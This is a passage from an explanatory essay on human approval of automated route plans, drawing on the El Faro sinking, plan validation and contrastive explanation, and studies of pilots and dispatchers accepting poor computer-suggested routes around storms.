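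An earlier file was old for another reason, a fault at the provider that resent the previous evening's storm data on the morning of 30 September. The data were at least 12 hours old when they arrived. The captain and chief mate reviewed this file and moved the course slightly south. About two hours later, the captain said the ship would pass about 60 miles south of the eye.

The provider also offered an update with current storm data half an hour after each main file, but no one aboard El Faro ever requested it. The captain and officers didn't know about the lag, according to the text of a Coast Guard investigation published by PassageMaker. NTSB's illustrated digest *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro* reports that the company also hadn't formally trained its crews to use BVS.

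Old data don't fully explain the El Faro captain's decision, because he also heard newer figures. At 23:13 the third mate phoned him with the latest bulletin and said that at 04:00 the ship would be 22 miles from the centre of a storm with 100-knot winds. The mate suggested turning south. At 01:20 the second mate also proposed a southerly course. The captain refused both times and didn't come to the bridge. The NTSB gave his failure to avoid the hurricane as the cause and the operator's poor oversight as a contributing factor (FreightWaves' *NTSB releases final report on El Faro investigation*).

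Still, an approval screen could easily have warned him that a newer forecast was already on board. It should also show when the hazard was observed, because a file's timestamp can be misleading. For example, the age displayed on a cockpit radar image counts from when the provider assembled the image. The weather in it can be up to 20 minutes older than the displayed age, according to AVweb's *NTSB Warns Pilots*. A storm moving at 40 knots covers about 13 nautical miles in that time. The article describes two fatal accidents in which images labelled one minute old showed weather from several minutes earlier. The NTSB said in its safety alert, *In-Cockpit NEXRAD Mosaic Imagery*, that it knew of no discussion of this difference in several official guides for pilots.

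### Checks for software to run first

Software can reject many bad plans before a person looks at them. The simplest check is validation, in which a separate program steps through the plan and confirms that every leg stays in permitted areas, the battery reserve holds, and the legs' risks add up to less than the mission's limit. Checking one route is much easier than searching billions, so the program can be short enough for people to review every line. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate validator called VAL to check new plans against the original problem.

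The validator's inputs should be independent too. It should read the operator's own list of no-fly zones rather than a language model's translation, which may omit a zone. It should also use a second source of hazard data where one exists.

A few lines of code on El Faro could have checked the planned route against the 1-2-3 rule, which was still in use in 2015. A plan to pass 60 miles from the centre of a storm one day ahead breaks the rule however small the storm is, because the rule's margin alone is much wider than 60 miles.

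Simulation over many weather cases is slower but covers more. The planner has usually tested its plan on an ensemble of forecasts already, so a second simulation is most useful if it uses forecasts the planner didn't use to choose the plan. It should also follow the whole mission plan, including the decisions to wait or turn back. Suppose a boat diverts to a harbour in 8 of 200 simulated voyages, and the harbour has a gale in 6 of the 200. If all 6 gales occur during those 8 diversions, the harbour fails 6 of the 8 times the boat needs it, even though it has a gale in only 3% of all cases. This happens because the same storm hits both the route and the harbour. An approver who sees the eight storm tracks on a map can spot the problem immediately.

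A sensitivity test measures how wrong an input must be before the choice of route changes. For El Faro, a 60-mile error in the hurricane's forecast position, in the wrong direction, would put its centre on the ship. From 2010 to 2014, the Hurricane Center's forecasts were off by an average of 45 miles at 24 hours and 60 miles at 36 hours. The storm data in that morning's BVS file were from the previous afternoon, so the forecast for the early hours of 1 October was made about 36 hours ahead. A current bulletin would have reduced that to about 24 hours.

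If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, the chances are roughly:

| Forecast used for the plan | Average error | Centre passes at least 30 miles closer than planned | Centre passes on the wrong side of the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current bulletin, 24 hours ahead | 45 miles | 20% | 5% |
| BVS file, 36 hours ahead | 60 miles | 27% | 11% |

The old data doubled the chance of ending up on the wrong side of the storm, but a plan with a 60-mile margin was dangerous even with current data. Joaquin was also harder to forecast than most storms. The Hurricane Center's forecasts from the morning of 30 September and the evening before were off by 62 and 104 miles, respectively, for the storm's position at 08:00 on 1 October.

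The same test works for numbers people chose. In the earlier example of a boat that could sail or wait in port, the choice depends on whether the delay costs $10,000 or $20,000, and an operator who isn't sure which is right should know that.

### Why this route and not another?

Someone who asks why the vehicle took road A usually wants to know why it took that road instead of a different route. To answer, someone has to work out what would have happened on the other route, which might have taken longer (*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026)). This kind of answer is called a contrastive explanation.

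People reviewing a plan mostly ask for one. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three different problems and collected 168 questions, of which about 90% asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. Their system answers by planning again. For a route, it would work like this:

1. The operator asks why the boat doesn't pass west of the island.
2. The software turns the question into a constraint: the route must pass west of the island.
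3. The same planner solves the problem again with this constraint.
4. The validator checks the new plan.
5. The operator compares the two plans and their costs side by side, and can ask another question.

The answer might be that the western route takes five hours longer but lowers the risk of a gale from 6% to 1%. An operator with time to spare could reasonably choose it. The method was tested on standard planning problems, such as scheduling lifts and astronauts' work, none of which involved weather. The extra constraint typically added less than four seconds to the planning time, though in one case it added almost two minutes.

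The method's main weakness is that both plans rely on the same information. It assumes that the operator and the planner agree on the goal, the possible actions and, for the most part, the starting situation. If the captain of El Faro had asked such a system why he shouldn't take the longer route along the coast of Cuba, it could have replied, using 12-hour-old data, that the direct route was faster and passed 60 miles from the storm. That answer would have been correct for the data but would have made him more confident in a bad plan.

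The comparison can also be unfair if the planner finds a good version of its own route but a poor version of the operator's alternative. The planner should therefore spend as much computing time on the alternative as on its own route. If it finds no plan that meets the operator's constraint, it should report whether it proved that none exists or only ran out of time.

The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes another approach, called model reconciliation, which looks for differences between the user's understanding of the problem and the planner's model of it. It then tries to change the user's understanding to convince them that the plan is good. This is useful when the planner's model is right, but if an operator knows that a harbour is closed and the model doesn't include the closure, the model is what needs correcting.

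Contrastive explanation answers the operator's questions, but an operator may not know which inputs to ask about. Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Why is My Route Different Today?*, developed a way to find the few traffic delays that explain a detour. Each road segment e has a travel time ℓ(e) without traffic and u(e) with current traffic. The ideal explanation would be the smallest set of delays that still makes the proposed route the fastest when every other road is clear. Finding this set exactly is too hard on large maps, so the method allows partial delays and looks for weights w(e) that

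minimise the sum over all segments of τ(e) × (w(e) − ℓ(e))
subject to ℓ(e) ≤ w(e) ≤ u(e), with the proposed route still the fastest

where τ(e) sets how much each unit of delay counts. In an example from Seattle, the explanation for a long detour is heavy traffic on a single bridge.

A route planner could do the same with a hazard map by setting ℓ to a cell's cost in fair weather and u to its cost with the hazard. If the map has 40 hazards and two of them explain the detour, the operator can check the age and source of those two first. This works only when the cost of a route is the sum of the costs along it, which is true on a weighted hazard map but generally not for the CVaR of a whole voyage.

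Another limitation of the method is that the simplest explanation never includes delays on the proposed route, because they can only make that route look worse. This omission matters more for safety than for traffic. The operator can learn from the explanation why the planner avoided the usual route, but has to look for dangers on the new one in the entry for the narrowest margin.

### Consent, veto or bounds

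An operator can consent to each plan, veto a plan within a set time, or approve bounds within which the planner may replan.

| Form of approval | When it suits | If the operator doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to each plan | Plans are few, there is time to read them, and the vehicle can wait safely | The new plan doesn't start, and the vehicle keeps to its approved plan or goes to its fallback state |
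| Veto within a time window | Waiting is costly, a mistake is easy to reverse, and the operator is known to be watching | The plan goes ahead, if the operator has acknowledged seeing it |
| Approval of bounds | The planner must replan faster than a person can read, or out of contact | The planner carries on inside the bounds and takes a fallback at the edge |

*Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred automation that waited for their consent, mainly because it kept them in control. When time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical, they leaned more towards letting the automation act first. But the value of consent depends on how well pilots check the proposed action. In simulated descents, they often failed to notice that an action they were asked to approve conflicted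 with their clearance or its goals, especially under time pressure (Olson and Sarter, 2001, *Management by consent in human-machine systems*).

If a plan goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it, silence can mean either that the operator accepts the plan or that a message was lost. Suppose 5% of messages are lost and the operator would reject 4% of plans. Under a veto, 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of plans are bad ones that go ahead because a message was lost. If plans instead need the operator's consent, 0.05 × 0.96 = 4.8% are good ones that don't start. The veto therefore does less harm only if carrying out a bad plan is less than 24 times as bad as holding up a good one. That may be true of a change of speed in open water, but it is very unlikely to be true of a course towards a hurricane.

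The acknowledgement in the table removes most of this ambiguity. The countdown should start when the operator presses a button to confirm that the plan is on the screen. If nobody presses it, the system should treat the plan as unapproved, and a vehicle already under way should use a fallback that the operator approved before departure.

Stepping in only when something goes wrong is hard to time. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, gave air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers simulated incidents in a future system where aircraft mostly chose their own routes. Controllers who intervened early had little evidence to justify it and took on extra work, while those who waited had to take over as the situation was getting worse. An automatic alarm didn't solve this, because its threshold tended to set it off too early or too late.

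Dekker and Woods also distinguish a problem in the process from a problem in how others are handling it. A storm moving towards a boat is a problem in the process, and the planner may be handling it well. The operator needs to know when the planner is running out of options, so a message such as "one reachable shelter left, down from three" is more useful than another storm alarm.

An operator who approves bounds approves every plan they allow. If a boat may go anywhere in a corridor 40 miles wide, the operator should see the most dangerous route in that corridor as well as the one currently planned. The bounds also need a limit on total mission risk that replanning can't reset.

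One mission can use all three forms. An operator might consent to the voyage plan, have five minutes to veto a change of speed, and let the boat steer around floating debris within 500 metres of its track.

### A sample approval sheet

In this invented example, a drone has to take blood samples from a clinic to a hospital laboratory by 16:00. It flies at 100 km/h in still air and has 100 minutes of battery, of which the operator keeps 10 in reserve. A storm cell is moving towards the route at 30 km/h, and flying within 10 km of it is dangerous. The forecast of the storm's position at its closest approach has a standard deviation of 5 km.

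| Item | Entry at 13:55 |
|---|---|
| Proposed plan | Leave at 14:00, fly 95 km by the southern route, arrive at 15:03 |
| Objective and limit | Earliest arrival, with at most a 2% chance over the whole flight of coming within 10 km of the cell |
| Hazard inputs | Radar: observed 13:50, image made 13:54. Wind: 06:00 model run, 10 km/h headwind. Obstacles: June survey. Nothing newer available |
| Deciding assumption | The cell's position. The choice stays the same if the cell passes up to 5.7 km nearer or 6.3 km further away than forecast |
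| Rejected: direct route now | 80 km, arrives at 14:53, passes 14 km from the cell, 21% risk |
| Rejected: direct route in 90 minutes | Arrives at 16:23, 1.8% risk, misses the deadline |
| Narrowest margins | Storm: 26 km from the cell, halfway, at 14:32 (0.07% risk). Battery: 37 minutes left on arrival |
| Fallbacks | Until 14:20, return to the clinic. From 14:20 to 14:37, land at the airfield 55 km along the route. After 14:37, continue to the hospital, which must confirm by 14:35 that its landing pad is clear |
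| Not modelled | New storm cells, and gusts more than 10 km from the cell |
| Approval ends if | Take-off is after 14:04, the radar data prove more than 3 minutes older than stated, the headwind exceeds 20 km/h before halfway, or a new cell appears within 40 km of the route |
| No answer by 13:59 | The drone stays on the ground |

The 0.07% estimate is probably too low, but the plan can tolerate a fairly large error. If the forecast's real standard deviation is 7.5 km instead of 5 km, the risk rises to 1.7%, which is still within the limit. The direct route would also meet the limit only if the forecast had placed the storm more than 6 km too close to it.

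The cancellation times come from the 5.7 km in the "deciding assumption" row. The storm cell covers that distance in about 11 minutes, so the drone can fall up to 11 minutes behind the storm forecast before the risk goes over 2%. Leaving late, using old radar data and flying into a stronger headwind all use up the same 11 minutes. The sheet allows 4 minutes for a late take-off, 3 for old radar data and 4 for the headwind. If it allowed 11 minutes for each, the drone could be 33 minutes behind and would more likely than not come within 10 km of the cell.

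The fallback times also depend on the storm. The drone has enough battery to turn for home as late as 14:49, but it would then pass the halfway point again just after 15:00. By then the storm would be about 16 km closer, with a roughly even chance of being within 10 km. The sheet therefore sets 14:20 as the latest time to turn for home, before the drone has passed the storm.

In the few minutes before the deadline, the operator should first check when the radar data were collected. If the data were 20 minutes older than stated, as can happen with cockpit images, the cell would be 10 km closer than the planner assumed. The real risk would then be about 12%, but the sheet would still show 0.07%.

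## Do human approvers catch bad routes?

The drone operator in the last example has four minutes to realise that a radar image may be older than it looks. Airline pilots faced a similar test in an early-1990s experiment funded by NASA and the FAA. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues asked 30 pilots to reroute flights around storms with a computer's help. In one case, the computer suggested a poor route. Four in ten pilots chose it when using the version of the software that gave the most help, compared with one in ten using the simplest version.

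### Three ways to offer help

The pilots came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each worked alone at two screens. One had a map of the United States with radar, clouds and winds, both current and forecast for an hour later. The other compared up to four routes by arrival time, distance and remaining fuel. Smith and colleagues assigned ten pilots at random to each version of the software:

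- The sketching group drew routes by clicking from one waypoint to the next, and the computer filled in altitudes, times and fuel.
- The on-request group could also set the most turbulence and rain they would accept, and ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic group had both of these tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start of each case. According to the forecast, that route had no turbulence or rain.

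After training, every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

For the third case, Smith and colleagues picked weather, based on real data, because it made the software fail. A flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, had storms scattered across its path, some too tall for the aircraft to fly over. With the limits set to no turbulence and no rain, the software chose an eastern route between two severe storm cells. It treated the forecast as certain, so it didn't account for the chance that the cells would grow and close the gap, as summer storms in Texas easily can. A pilot who allowed light turbulence and rain got a much better route to the west.

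| Pilots out of ten who | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: examined routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: chose the slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: examined more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: chose the longer route, away from the storm's path | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but the counts are four and one, which is weak support for a ratio. They give significance levels for several other comparisons but not for this one. Chance alone would produce differences this large between the three groups about 30% of the time, according to the chi-square test they used for the second case.

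The order of the cases is another problem. By the third case, the automatic group had already received two good suggestions, which may have made them more willing to accept a bad one. Since everyone saw the cases in the same order, the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggestion from the effect of the computer's good record. But someone who approves real routes would usually have seen a long run of good ones, so the order may have made the test more realistic.

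In the earlier example, the planner proposes a dangerous route once in 1,000 missions and the operator catches four in five, so one goes ahead every 5,000 missions. In the automatic group, six of the ten pilots avoided the poor route. If operators caught dangerous routes at that rate, one would go ahead every 2,500 missions. With only ten pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 1,400 missions to one in 8,200.

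### Why looking at alternatives didn't protect them

The pilots in the automatic group don't seem to have trusted the computer so much that they stopped thinking. Nine of the ten examined more than one kind of route in the third case, more than in either of the other groups, and all ten looked at the radar. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice or to miss what it doesn't flag, despite evidence against it, may therefore not fully explain their choices.

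In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, the journal version of the study, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) call "overreliance" too shallow an explanation to guide design. They infer a different explanation from what the pilots said as they worked. After seeing the suggested eastern route, several pilots produced a western route for comparison. They checked the western route for turbulence, found a moderate amount at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it. They saw no other plausible option, so they took the eastern route without considering that the forecast around it might be wrong.

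The comparison was unfair to the western route. The computer had designed the eastern route to avoid all forecast turbulence, so a check for forecast turbulence would always favour it. But a small forecast error could make the eastern route dangerous, and the screen offered no way to test for that.

Pilots could also avoid the western route's turbulence by changing altitude. One pilot in the automatic group rejected a western route because the forecast had moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet. A pilot in the on-request group, who had received the same suggestion to fly east, chose the western route and raised the altitude of one leg to avoid the turbulence. He added that he might have to change the route later, depending on how the storms developed.

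The first case shows how a display can prompt people to think about uncertainty. The best way round that storm was to the north, and the computer's northern route was reasonable. Only two of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose it, while six stayed further from the storm. To draw a northern route, they had to zoom in and choose the next waypoint, and at one point they could see that the shorter leg passed close to the storm. Some then asked what would happen if the storm moved further north than forecast. Most pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine, and only half of the automatic group displayed the network of airways and waypoints.

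This account is more useful to designers than "overtrust" because it identifies things they can change, such as when the suggestion appears and which part of the route the pilot sees up close. It is less secure as a psychological explanation, because it comes from the same think-aloud records it explains. Before the experiment, Smith and colleagues predicted that the automatic group would examine fewer alternatives and think less about uncertainty. In the third case, they were wrong about alternatives but seem to have been right about uncertainty.

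At least two of the eight pilots who chose the eastern route soon changed their minds and said in the debriefing that they preferred the western one. One was the pilot in the automatic group who had rejected the western route for its turbulence. The other was the only pilot in the sketching group to choose the eastern route. He had picked one waypoint at a time, always avoiding the nearest storm, and never compared the two directions as a whole. Being debriefed may have made the two pilots suspect that something was wrong, but their change of mind suggests that they already knew enough to reject the eastern route.

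### What pilots lose without a suggestion

In the second case, the computer's advice was good and the pilots without it did worse. A line of storms blocked a flight from Oakland, California, to Joliet, Illinois. The detours to the north and south were almost equally long, but the northern one had tailwinds and the southern one had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map.

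Chance alone would produce differences this large between the groups only 4.4% of the time, so the experiment provides stronger statistical evidence that suggestions help than that they harm. But the benefit was partly luck, because the software searched for the shortest route and the winds happened to favour that side. Only three pilots in the on-request group looked at the wind map, yet nine pilots in that group went north. If the winds had been reversed, the same habits could have sent most of the group the slow way.

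Sketching routes was also hard. In the third case, two pilots each made six attempts before settling on a route, and another went east around the entire storm system, burning 24% more fuel than the western route.

Whether early suggestions help depends on how often they are bad. Suppose all good suggestions are like the one in the second case, so that pilots working without them lose an average of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 minutes per flight. Suppose all bad ones are like the one in the third case, where the automatic group was 30 percentage points more likely to take the poor route. If a poor route is on average as bad as a 1,000-minute delay, pilots do better without suggestions once more than about 1 in 95 is bad. If it is as bad as a 10,000-minute delay, the threshold is about 1 in 940. These figures are very rough because the groups had only ten members each, but they show why a design that suits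 fuel planning could be wrong for storms.

Approvers sometimes disagree without anyone having made an error. In the fourth case, a single storm near Dallas was drifting towards the faster of two routes. Ten of the 30 pilots accepted an extra 3 minutes and 368 pounds of fuel to pass on the other side. Smith and colleagues say there is no objective way to decide who was right. An airline that wanted its approvers to agree would have to state how much fuel a wider margin is worth.

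### Does a second approver help?

American airlines already require two people, the captain and a dispatcher, to approve a flight. The dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground, must be thoroughly familiar with the weather on the route. The two may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely, according to the rules quoted in *Operational Perspective* (Makings, 2022), a presentation for the dispatchers' professional federation.

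Dispatchers seem open to the same influence as pilots. Layton, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (1993). In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), Smith, McCoy and Layton analysed the dispatchers together with the 30 pilots and concluded that a suggestion that arrives while a person is still working out the problem can change how that person sees the situation and judges the alternatives. A poor suggestion can push the person strongly towards a poor decision.

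If a captain and a dispatcher each have a 40% chance of accepting a poor route, and their mistakes are independent, both accept it 16% of the time. If they make the same mistakes because they see the same screen, the figure could be as high as 40%. If one of them instead plans without seeing the suggestion and, like the sketching group, has a 10% chance of choosing the poor route, both would choose it 4% of the time, again assuming independence. Both would probably misjudge a difficult storm, so the real figure would be higher.

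Layton and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the crew reviews the dispatcher's proposed routes or the dispatcher reviews the crew's, but they didn't test it. It also works only if the second person's objections can change the route, and those of the mates on El Faro didn't.

### Time pressure

The pilots in these experiments had up to about 20 minutes per case and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time. Real approvers often have less time, and the pilots in the simulated descents described earlier checked less well when time was short.

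*Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid* (Watts, Christmann and colleagues, 2012) reviews how stress affects decisions, drawing mostly on research from outside route planning. People under stress tend to settle on one solution, take in less information, and work faster but make more mistakes. When a computer gives them a plan, they may look only for information that supports it, or reinterpret contradictory information to fit. Stress can also make them ignore the computer altogether, so a hurried approver could reject a good plan as well as accept a bad one.

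In their own experiment, airline pilots in a simulator had to decide where to land in an emergency, using a ranked list of landing sites. They could turn a dial to sort the list by different criteria. Sorting led to better choices in most of the cases tested. It made the choice slower on average, but faster in emergencies that the pilots didn't know well. An experienced pilot may already know where to land in a familiar emergency, so reading the list takes extra time.

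This is encouraging evidence about good advice, but it doesn't show that a sortable list helps pilots catch bad advice. An expert's opinion determined the list's scores, and Watts and colleagues also judged the pilots' choices against an expert's ranking. Each emergency had one clearly best site. A test of whether pilots catch errors would have put a closed or flooded runway at the top of the list and counted how many pilots noticed.

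### One person, many vehicles

Approvers have the least time to check each plan when one person approves plans for a whole fleet. Lachter presented a NASA concept for airliners with smaller crews, in which automation does more of the flight planning and dispatchers on the ground reroute aircraft around weather. The dispatchers would also alert pilots who left their route or failed to act on a warning. A storm would create many of these tasks at once.

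Average workload hides such peaks. Suppose one operator supervises 20 boats, each boat submits a new plan every four hours, and checking a plan takes four minutes. The operator spends 20 minutes of every hour checking plans. If a storm makes every boat replan hourly, each hour's plans take 80 minutes to check. The operator then has to cut each check to three minutes or less, or leave some plans unread, when the plans are most likely to be wrong.

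One response is to let software choose which plans the operator reads. If it ranks them by the planner's risk estimate, the operator won't see the mistakes that matter most. In the third flight-planning case, the eastern route had no turbulence or rain in the forecast, so it would have ranked among the safest plans. A better ranking would start with the plans that a small change in the forecast could make dangerous.

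The rarity of dangerous routes also makes careful approvers look bad. Suppose the planner proposes one dangerous route in every 1,000, and an operator rejects 80% of dangerous routes and 5% of sound ones. At 40 plans a shift, the operator would see a dangerous route about every 25 shifts. Out of 1,000 plans, the operator rejects about 50 sound ones and, on average, 0.8 dangerous ones. Only about one rejection in 63 is necessary, so a manager reviewing the record could easily conclude that the operator delays boats for no reason.

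An employer can measure how well its operators catch errors by adding deliberately bad plans to the queue and blocking the vehicle from carrying them out. If operators reject 40 out of 50, their true rate of catching bad plans is probably between 66% and 90%. Without such tests, it is hard to tell whether an operator checks every plan or just approves them all, because nearly all the plans are good.

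### Which remedies have been tried?

The sketching group comes closest to testing whether it helps to ask people for their own plan first. They had the lowest rate of poor choices in the third case, but their flights were longer in the second and they made repeated attempts at drawing a route. Because they never saw a computer's suggestion, the experiment doesn't show what happens when people plan first and then compare. They might simply defend the plan they drew. Ten minutes of sketching is a small delay for a single ocean crossing, but the operator of 20 boats in a storm would need more than three hours.

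In a lighter version, the approver would write down only a direction and a reason, such as "west, because the gap in the east could close", before seeing the suggestion. This would take seconds and record whether the person had thought about the forecast. Neither Smith and colleagues nor Watts and colleagues tried it.

Software can criticise a plan after the person has made it, so that a bad suggestion can't shape the person's first look at the problem. Smith's list of publications, *Personal favorites from our work at OSU*, includes a 1999 experiment on this kind of interactive critiquing, applied to identifying antibodies in blood samples. A blood sample contains particular antibodies, and the software can check an answer step by step. Success in the laboratory may not carry over to routes past a storm, which have no such definite answer. Software that criticises routes would also need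 its own test for danger. If it treated the forecast as certain, as the planner in the third case did, it would approve the eastern route and might criticise a pilot who chose the western one.

*Showing several routes.* Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the data to choose between them. They warn that pilots may then consider only the routes shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of the routes shown is bad. Similarly, Watts and colleagues point out that the alternates page on a Boeing 777 shows four airports at a time, in order of arrival time, and may leave out the best choice in a severe emergency.

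The third case is also a reason for caution about showing several routes, because most of the automatic group compared routes and four of them still chose the wrong one. Routes from one planner also share that planner's omissions. Showing several helps most if the screen applies the same tests to each, including what happens if the storm is 30 miles from its forecast position. Computing the extra routes takes little time, but comparing them takes up the approver's attention.

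Airlines are already adopting this remedy for other reasons. Kalitta Air's *Transforming Flight Planning* (May 2026) describes new software that fully computes several routes at once, where the cargo airline's dispatchers had previously compared estimates. The supplier, Skywise (2026), reports from preliminary data that flights had 2% more room for cargo and arrived up to 41 minutes faster. A Kalitta manager praised the comparison table for showing cost, crew time and whether a route is valid. These figures measure efficiency rather than safety, and a faster route could still go through a closing gap.

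Layton and colleagues propose a warning when a route passes too close to a developing storm. The software could instead withhold any suggestion that does so. They tested neither. Withholding the suggestion would have removed the bad advice in the third case, but the pilots would then have had to sketch their own routes, and one of the ten who did that chose the eastern route anyway. As with other warnings, the threshold would be hard to set, since every summer flight across Texas might trigger it.

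The first case suggests a simpler version of the same idea, which is to open every proposed route zoomed in where its margin is narrowest. Pilots who zoomed in on the storm and the route thought about forecast error without being prompted. This view might work better than the number on the approval sheet, but the experiment is only weak evidence for that because the pilots who zoomed in were also drawing the route.

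A planner that uses an ensemble forecast would be less likely to suggest the eastern route, but it could still use old data or miss a hazard.

To catch those mistakes, an approver needs information the planner didn't have. The engineers who checked Claude's Mars routes had such information. For the drone in the last section, the approver might call the airfield halfway along the route and ask what the sky looks like. The call would take a minute or two, and the answer wouldn't depend on the age of the radar image.
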